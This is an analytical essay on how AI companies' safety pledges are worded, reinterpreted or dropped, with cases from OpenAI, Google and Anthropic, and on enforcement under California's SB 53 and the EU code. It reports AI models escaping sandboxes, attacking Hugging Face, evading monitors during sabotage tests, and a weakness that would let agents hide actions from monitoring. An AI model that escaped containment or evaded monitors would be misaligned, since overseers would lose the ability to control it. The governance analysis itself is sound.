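In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. According to the institute, every such proposal depends on companies in several countries stopping together on terms that all of them can verify, and no company has offered to go first. The proposals also leave open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide, so a company could support them publicly for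 years without having to slow down.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a document on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

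Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It is also to have an outside auditor assess the same thing, and an independent committee of its board oversee it all. Checked against the six elements of a promise, the accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | 16 companies | Six companies |
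| What they must do | Eight broad duties, such as "protecting children" | Set up controls, a checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Trigger | A model stronger than the industry's best or the company's own | Training and deploying frontier models |
| Deadline | Start at once, until regulation takes over | None reported |
| Who judges | Nobody | An auditor and a committee of the company's own board |
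| Consequence of failing | None | None reported, beyond fixing the problem |

The biggest improvement is that anyone could check whether a company has an outside auditor and a board committee, if the company discloses them. This requires more than most frameworks did in 2025. Of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, seven didn't mention internal audit, and only three had any real provision for a board committee on risk.

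The auditors must apply a much weaker standard. The controls have to be "robust", but the auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a company designed a monitor to catch half of its models' attempts to break into other computers, and it did catch half, an auditor could truthfully report that it was operating as intended. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar limit, since its outside reviewers checked whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

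Companies must also ensure that their models don't hack or access other systems "in unintended ways". That wording responds to real incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. But the wording still lets a company argue after an incident about what it had intended.

Each company is to "partner with" its auditor, which suggests that it will choose and pay the firm. Neither account of the accord mentions an outside body to approve the choice or a duty to publish the auditor's findings. None of the 12 frameworks from 2025 committed the company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. If the audits work the same way, the public may learn little more than that an audit took place.

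Mascellino reports that the accord says companies "should" set up these controls, which is softer than "will". But the signatories also committed to the measures whether or not they become law, so a company that did nothing would struggle to claim it had only expressed an opinion. A company that planned to appoint an auditor eventually could defend itself more easily, because it could always say the work was under way. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how, or how soon, anyone would deal with a breach.

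None of the four measures requires a company to stop training or withdraw a model. The auditor can report a serious problem, and the board committee must ensure that someone fixes it, but the company could keep selling the system in the meantime. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set the standards that will bind them, which is another promise to decide later.

The accord's defenders have a reasonable case. Trump calls it "morally binding", and a public signature does make it more embarrassing for a company to be caught without an auditor. The accord may also have some legal force, since consumer-protection law can treat a false public claim as deception. Its short, general text lets six quite different companies try different methods and change those that fail. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary pledges have this advantage, and Stelling and colleagues think loose wording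 may suit a framework meant to help a company learn.

A company that does not know which safety tests it will use in 2028 can still name its auditor today and promise to publish the first report by a specific date.

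## What AI developers did when a pledge came due

Several AI pledges have come due, or arguably have. Of the six cases below, four concern OpenAI, and only one involved a company saying plainly that it was giving up its promise.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could leave too little time for safety. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

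OpenAI's pledge is more concrete than most because it gives a probability and a time limit. But OpenAI offers these only as an example, using the words "typical" and "might", and it decides which projects are value-aligned and how likely they are to succeed. It is also unclear whether success means building AGI or building it first. If OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 70 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, but only a 30 per cent chance of doing so before OpenAI does, the rival meets the condition under the first meaning but not the second.

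Because the condition is a probability, nobody can say exactly when a rival met it. By March 2026 people were already claiming that it had been met, and OpenAI's own forecasts have since made that claim more plausible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by lawyers from two advocacy groups, chief executive Sam Altman expects the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If OpenAI is that close, it is hard to believe that no competitor has an even chance of succeeding within two years.

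OpenAI hasn't publicly declared that any rival meets the condition, and it hasn't stopped competing. In April 2026, Altman published a new set of principles that leaves out the promise. The closest replacement is a statement that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", which a company can do while still competing. The German technology site heise found in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) that the focus had moved from the long-term risks of AGI to AI as a tool that is already changing society.

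OpenAI hasn't said whether it has complied with the Charter's promise, and hasn't needed to, because it can say that the promise stands and has not yet come due. The Charter is still on its website with the promise intact, and the company agreed to keep publishing it when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure in 2025. Altman didn't explain why the new principles leave out the promise, although he promises in them to be open about such changes.

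OpenAI may believe that no rival qualifies. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If he is right, joining a competitor might not make AGI safer. It could also combine the work of two of the most powerful developers, and in the same Charter OpenAI undertakes not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". These would be decent reasons for not acting on the promise, but OpenAI would have to state them before anyone could assess them.

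### "Benefits all of humanity"

The nonprofit at the top of OpenAI has to describe its mission on its annual tax return. The programmer Simon Willison put the versions side by side, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found these main changes:

| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible; share plans openly |
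| 2018 | Drops the sentence about sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself build and deploy safe AI, rather than help the world to do so |
| 2022 | Adds that the AI "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement does not mention safety, how evenly to spread the benefits, or freedom from financial pressure. OpenAI had also backed its mission with a cap on investors' profits.

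The pressure to restructure came from fundraising. Gioino (2026) recounts in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured so that investors could own shares without a cap. The restructuring, completed in October 2025, removed the cap and left the nonprofit with a 26 per cent stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion.

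A hypothetical example shows what the public may have lost. Suppose the cap had limited investors to a total of $1 trillion, with the rest going to the nonprofit. If the company made $1.2 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would get $200 billion under the cap and $312 billion from a 26 per cent stake. If the company made $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the stake. The cap is worth most to the nonprofit if AGI makes its owner extraordinarily rich, which is the future the mission is about.

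OpenAI said that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity. That claim is hard to disprove, because "benefits all of humanity" could describe a company that gives its nonprofit nine tenths of a fortune or one that gives it a quarter. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability who first noticed the latest change, wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

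Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, alleged in a lawsuit that it had breached its charitable obligations. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* that a federal jury unanimously rejected the breach claims in May because Musk had brought them too late. The verdict therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

In OpenAI's favour, its short mission statement is almost the same as a sentence in the 2018 Charter, so the company didn't invent it in 2024 to please investors. Building advanced AI costs far more than donors were likely to give. The nonprofit now has a very large endowment instead of a claim on profits above a cap that they might never have reached. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide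 on safety and security.

### The safeguards OpenAI planned to specify later

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

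The halt therefore ends when OpenAI writes the standard, which it can do at any time. OpenAI also pledges in the framework to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while it develops a Critical model. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what that phrase means in practice. It gave none for Critical models, as a critic pointed out at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The company intended to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

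On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had Critical capabilities. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra did. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped its protective sandbox and run commands on the host computer.

By then, OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, though it continued smaller-scale training. It did so because its agents had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because of the early evidence about Astra. On 18 August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on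 its new AI safety monitoring* described the company as rewriting the framework.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI released the model on 3 September. When Not For Private Gain published its report that month, the framework still had no Critical standard.

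The order of events matters because OpenAI's promise to halt applied to a Critical model without specified safeguards, and OpenAI never publicly said it had such a model. It went from "cannot rule out" to "Critical, with sufficient safeguards" in under four weeks, announcing the formal finding together with the assurance that made a halt unnecessary. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its measures "at the moment of need" instead of basing them on standards it had set beforehand.

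Several points count in OpenAI's favour. The framework doesn't state where OpenAI must specify its safeguards, and the company described them at some length in public posts. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it watches. In one test based on the Hugging Face attack, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. A standard written in April 2025 might also have failed to cover an attack coordinated by hundreds of agents.

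OpenAI was also frank about a weakness. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to. But OpenAI had not set a standard beforehand that outsiders could use to judge whether this was acceptable. It set the pass mark after seeing the model's results, so it can't show that it would have chosen the same mark without them.

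### The pause that ended after eleven days

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume only when it was confident of its safeguards. Pachocki had set a similar test in August, telling reporters that the company wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

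OpenAI spent the pause moving its research environments offline and having teams of its own AI agents try to escape from them. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October.

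OpenAI announced the decision on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, when the training had already been running for three weeks. The company attributed the decision to stronger defences and said its tests had found no path online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. This statement does not rule out paths that are difficult to exploit, or paths that monitors would notice agents using.

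A day earlier, two groups that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the fixes.

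OpenAI promised to be confident in the security of its systems before resuming, and there is no reason to think it wasn't. The promise is very weak because OpenAI could resume with insecure systems and still keep it, as long as it felt confident in them. Outsiders could have checked a promise not to resume until METR and Redwood had confirmed the repairs.

Still, the pause cost the company money, and the company used the time to attack its own defences. It published embarrassing findings that it could have kept quiet, and it reported a flaw in a widely used data compression tool to the tool's maintainers. A fixed checklist might have produced a worse result, because the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew to list. Confidence may be the best test a security team can apply from day to day, but the team's employer loses money every day the team says no.

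### Google and the updated model

A pledge to test new models before release depends on what counts as "new" and "release". In 2025, Google was in a dispute over whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had labelled "experimental", counted as released. Such a label can delay when a pledge takes effect, even though people are already using the model.

A similar dispute followed in February 2026, and Gallagher describes it in detail in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks whether AI companies break or change their safety policies. Google had pledged in its framework to run evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

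On 12 February, Google released an update of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked a follow-up question, Google said that it had carried out further safety evaluations and that these showed the model to be safe.

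Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for seven days the public used a system whose evaluations Google hadn't published. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Even if Gallagher is right, Google may have kept its promise. On her account, it had committed to evaluate updates, which it says it did, and publishing the results is a separate matter. A model can also score higher only because it has more time to work on each problem, and it is debatable whether that makes it a new model. But Google's first defence doesn't fit its own wording very well, because the duty applied to a "material increase in performance", and a score that more than doubles looks like one, whatever the underlying model is called.

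OpenAI stretched a term in a similar way that same month. It classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. For models with that rating, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI argued that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

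The framework uses the term "long-range autonomy" to explain why High cyber models are risky. The list of required safeguards beside that explanation doesn't make such autonomy a condition and requires protection against misalignment for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's reading therefore has some basis in the document, but it treats part of the explanation as a condition of the rule. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

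### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained about the firmest promise any developer had made. According to a summary by the news site Semafor, the company promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

The pressure on Anthropic built up as its models improved and its competitors kept pace, and no single model forced it to choose. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have required a slowdown that would badly damage the business. He doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

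In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause and made restraint depend on how far ahead of its rivals it was. It didn't claim that the old wording had already allowed this. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member contrasted the more flexible approach with binding the company in advance.

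In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like this once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for enormous training runs won't accept commitments that reduce their returns. Anthropic's decision fits that prediction. It also fits a more generous explanation, that the company concluded a pause by one careful developer would give less careful ones the lead and leave the world no safer. Both explanations may be true, since a company can have a financial reason to be convinced by a good argument.

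### Promises that depend on rivals

Suppose every developer adopted Anthropic's new condition and promised to hold back only while it had a lead of at least six months. The promise would restrain at most one company, because only one can be that far ahead. If the top two were three months apart, it would restrain nobody. The condition therefore removes the restraint in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

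Anthropic also has to estimate its lead over competitors, and this is partly a guess because it can see its own unreleased models but not theirs. The experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that such a guess will tend to favour the company's own interests. A cautious company might overestimate its rivals in good faith and keep racing in response to a threat that doesn't exist.

OpenAI's clause on competitors concerns safeguards rather than pauses. It depends on whether another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, not on how close that developer is. Even if one has, OpenAI must remain more protective than that developer.

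That condition does some good. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and two companies with this clause both score 90. Neither could use the other as an excuse to weaken its safeguards, because each would have to stay above 90. But if a third developer released a dangerous model with a score of 40, both could drop to 41, provided they judged that this added no meaningful risk. OpenAI didn't rely on this clause when it released Astra, and instead defended the release based on its own safeguards.

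A company can also promise to do more if its rivals do the same. For example, it could promise to pause within thirty days if three named competitors publicly accept the same terms. It wouldn't have to do anything while the others refused, and its promise would give them a reason to agree. The companies' current clauses set out when they may do less, but don't commit anyone to do more if a rival is willing to join in.

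### Reinterpreting a pledge and rewriting it

The six cases followed different routes away from what readers probably expected:

| Pledge | Route | Did the company claim to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will assist a safer rival | Undeclared trigger | No, but the promise is still on its website |
| OpenAI's AGI will benefit all of humanity | Stretched term | Yes, the goal was "the same" |
| OpenAI will halt at Critical until it specifies safeguards | Deferred specification | Yes, the safeguards were sufficient |
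| OpenAI will resume training when confident | The maker's own confidence as the test | In effect, by describing its stronger defences |
| Google will evaluate materially better models | Stretched term | Yes, existing evaluations applied |
| Anthropic will pause at a danger threshold | Open rewriting, with a new condition on rivals | No, it withdrew the promise |

A company that reinterprets a pledge says that the wording always allowed what it is doing. It keeps the goodwill that the pledge earned, and critics have to argue about what "material" or "sufficient" means. A company that openly rewrites a pledge admits that the old wording didn't allow what it wants to do, so nobody has to prove a breach. Customers, staff and governments may be angry, but they know that they can no longer count on the original promise.

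The public may therefore harm itself by punishing companies that openly withdraw a pledge. The company in the earlier example gains 100 by reneging under vague wording and expects to lose 60, because observers recognize the breach only one time in five. If it withdraws the pledge openly, everyone notices, so it will do this only if it expects to lose less than 60 from their reaction. If critics would make it lose 150, it will use the vague excuse instead.

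A company can defeat a pledge as thoroughly by openly rewriting it as by breaching it. Anthropic never had to breach its promise to pause, because it removed the promise first. If a company can delete a commitment as soon as it becomes hard to keep, the commitment only describes the company's current plans. A notice period would help, such as a promise that any weaker version will take effect only after a year and won't apply to models the company is already training.

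OpenAI's change to its mission statement falls somewhere between reinterpretation and open rewriting. The company publicly replaced the wording in its tax return but insisted that the goal was the same. Its new principles are harder to classify because OpenAI left the old Charter online beside them. It can cite the Charter when asked whether it would still help a rival, and the principles when asked what guides it now.

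### What the cases can't prove about motive

Almost everything OpenAI did with Astra fits two explanations. A sincere company that discovered a new danger would slow down, build defences, test them and release the model once it thought they were good enough. A company that had decided to release the model in September whatever happened might do the same things if the defences were ready in time. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if the tests had gone badly.

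Internal documents could help, especially records of how a company understood a term before the pledge became hard to keep. Google's defence of Deep Think would look much better if its engineers had agreed in 2025 that more thinking time never counts as a new capability than if someone had come up with that argument on 12 February. Such records rarely become public. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is unusual, and he has an obvious interest in showing that his colleagues behaved well.

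Sometimes a company interprets its pledge against its own interest, which is better evidence of good faith. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of Critical, since the definition depends on phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". Instead it classified Astra as Critical, which brought delays and bad publicity. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, and that nobody at the company resisted.

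These six cases also can't show how often companies evade their pledges. Critics and journalists drew attention to them, and a company that keeps a promise seldom makes the news. OpenAI appears so often partly because it has made many promises and publishes enough about itself for others to check them, whereas a developer that promised and disclosed nothing would not appear at all.

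## What changes when a regulator or court can enforce the text

When critics disagreed with OpenAI about what its safety framework required, OpenAI's interpretation was final. Since January 2026, a California court has been able to overrule a developer's interpretation of its own framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and now has more reason to write one that is hard to violate.

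### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation.

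The law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, which turns a voluntary policy into a legal obligation. But the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, such as danger thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, and the law sets hardly any minimum for what the developer promises on each. A developer could write that it will consult outside experts when it thinks this would help, then consult nobody and still comply.

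The legislature was more exact where it wrote the terms itself. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the legislature still left some gaps. For example, developers must send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, but they can choose "another reasonable schedule" instead.

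A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If this rule had applied in 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to justify loosening their promises that year. But a developer can still weaken its framework at any time and explain the change afterwards.

California's attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. A California State Assembly analysis shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

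In the earlier model, a fine this size adds little to L, what a company loses if observers judge it to be in breach. The law may do more to raise q, the probability of that judgement. An attorney general can demand documents that outsiders never see, and a court can settle what the text means. A court's finding could also drive away customers, which might cost the company more than the fine.

SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its framework. The late amendments exempted statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover the duty to comply. If a developer sincerely and reasonably misreads its framework, skips a required test and announces that it has complied, the announcement is lawful, but skipping the test is still a violation.

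A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that the ban will discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where silence is safest. But companies still have to publish a framework and report on each new frontier model.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

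OpenAI argued that the safeguards were only for models with long-range autonomy. It called this its "intended meaning" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, and promised to make it more explicit in future versions. In a contract dispute, a court would normally give more weight to the words than to one side's later account of what it had intended.

The text of OpenAI's framework partly supports both sides. Its entry on long-range autonomy, which it lists as a separate research category, calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities. Read alone, that wording seems to cover any such model, but its position under the autonomy heading suggests that only autonomous models need the report.

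But an appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient, and one is to show that the model can't act autonomously. This option would have little purpose if models without autonomy were exempt from the start. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against misalignment.

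To use the option in the appendix, OpenAI would have needed good evidence that the model lacked autonomy, but it had only substitute tests. OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of ability. It couldn't measure autonomy well either, yet it concluded from the substitute tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked autonomy.

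Whether OpenAI had complied probably depended on the interpretation. OpenAI conceded in the system card that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation only as something "some have claimed", and no public ruling appears to have settled whether one occurred.

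Because of SB 53, OpenAI had to argue that it had complied, whereas under a purely voluntary pledge it could have said that it had changed its mind. The company could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the clause before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

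### A second framework for the regulators

OpenAI published new wording three months later in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026. The company designates this document as its official framework under SB 53. It also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it.

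Not For Private Gain calls the new document "a watered-down version" of the old one. A comparison of the clauses supports this in part:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models at the highest danger level | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Don't deploy until mitigations "sufficiently minimize risk" |
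| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third parties" if it considers this warranted and testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Misalignment | Safeguards for large-scale internal use of High cyber models | "Appropriate" mitigations, with no specific requirement |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant agents | Covers some, for the risk that they evade oversight |
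| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
| Changes | Review at least once a year | Assess at least once a year, and publish material changes with reasons within 30 days |

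The critics' best evidence is that OpenAI's new framework leaves out the old promise to stop development. The new definition of the highest cyber tier is otherwise almost word for word the old definition of Critical.

The newer wording, "may solicit", is weaker evidence of a retreat by OpenAI than it looks. OpenAI's earlier promise applied only if the company thought a model warranted outside testing, so it could have skipped the testing under either document. Not For Private Gain leaves out this condition when it lists what OpenAI dropped. Still, the old wording, unlike the new, committed OpenAI to act once it had decided that testing was warranted and found a suitable tester.

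The new framework has no equivalent of the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If OpenAI released a similar model today, critics would find it harder to allege a violation of SB 53.

Some of the changes make the new framework stricter. A model that might help to kill 200 people would fall below the old definition of severe harm but meets the new one. The lower threshold comes straight from SB 53, so here the law made OpenAI's text more demanding. The new framework also brings back manipulation as a risk, after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, although the company calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no detailed tiers for it.

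### Did enforceability weaken the wording?

OpenAI has an innocent explanation for the gaps. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties. SB 53 doesn't require a promise to halt development, so a document that covers only those duties doesn't need to contain one.

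A cautious lawyer might give the same advice to a company that intended to halt. Putting the promise in the official framework would expose the company to a fine without helping it meet any legal requirement. OpenAI also kept using the older document, the Preparedness Framework, and designated Astra as Critical under it in September.

These explanations make bad faith less likely, but the public is still affected because OpenAI's firmest promise is now in the document that is harder to enforce. The threat of a fine is a plausible reason for that, even if everyone involved was sincere.

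xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in August and September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, which complicates the argument. They may have been preparing for the law, which had been before the legislature since January, but companies also weaken promises that nobody can enforce. Several developers also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. One company's two documents can't show how much of the difference the law caused. A better test would compare developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, before and after the law took effect.

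Parts of SB 53 may still apply to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and the older document seems to fit. California could argue that OpenAI has to comply with both documents, though OpenAI would answer that it has designated only the newer one. The law also bans any misleading statement a developer makes about managing catastrophic risk, so a promise to halt that OpenAI never meant to keep could still be illegal, although its intent would be hard to prove.

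The company's practice may also be stricter than either document. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November blog post, OpenAI said that it requires a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, and that it considers training frontier models without live internet access responsible. Yet it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which the Preparedness Framework makes responsible for assessing the safeguards. OpenAI could abandon the stricter practices without breaching either framework unless it writes them into one.

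### Where the European code is more exact

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company could dispute whether a delay was undue. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. A provider has two days to make a first report after learning that its model may have been involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

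A provider can still dispute when it learned of an incident or whether the disruption was serious, but not the length of the two-day deadline.

The code also sets a six-month cycle for updating safety reports on a provider's most capable models. Under OpenAI's version, the company will decide every six months whether to update the report, but it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't "materially changed", if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. A company that always plans to release a more capable model within a month might therefore never need to update the old report.

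The most precise parts of the code concern reporting and paperwork. Companies largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI promises in its new framework to keep risks within "acceptable levels" without giving a number. But companies that sign the code must set out their criteria in advance and show their unredacted framework to the EU's AI Office, which gives the office something specific to challenge.

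Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

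### Can anyone enforce a promise to humanity?

SB 53 and the European code deal mainly with severe risks. Neither would make a company keep a promise to share the gains from AI or to let humanity decide how to use it. Anyone trying to enforce such a promise would have to rely on older, more general law.

American courts enforce a contract only if its terms are definite enough to determine whether someone broke it and what the remedy should be. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), New York's highest court held that an architect's promise to give an employee "a fair share of my profits" was too vague to enforce. Benjamin Cardozo dissented because he thought evidence could sometimes establish what a fair share was. A company's promise to share the benefits of AI "broadly" would face the same objection, and a court would find even less evidence of what "broadly" meant.

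A contract can be enforceable even if its wording is vague. Courts often enforce promises to use "best efforts", because they can look at how the parties behaved and what similar businesses usually do. A court couldn't use industry practice to interpret a pledge to hand control of advanced AI to humanity, because no industry has a customary way of doing that.

A promise to the public can be a contract if it is specific enough. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and sued. The company argued its advertisement was a mere boast, but the Court of Appeal made it pay, partly because of the deposit.

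Carlill had also done something in return for the promise by using the smoke ball as the advertisement directed. Most people do nothing in return for an AI pledge. A company that wanted the public to be able to enforce its pledge could say what people must do to accept it, state the amount it would pay, and put the money in an independent account.

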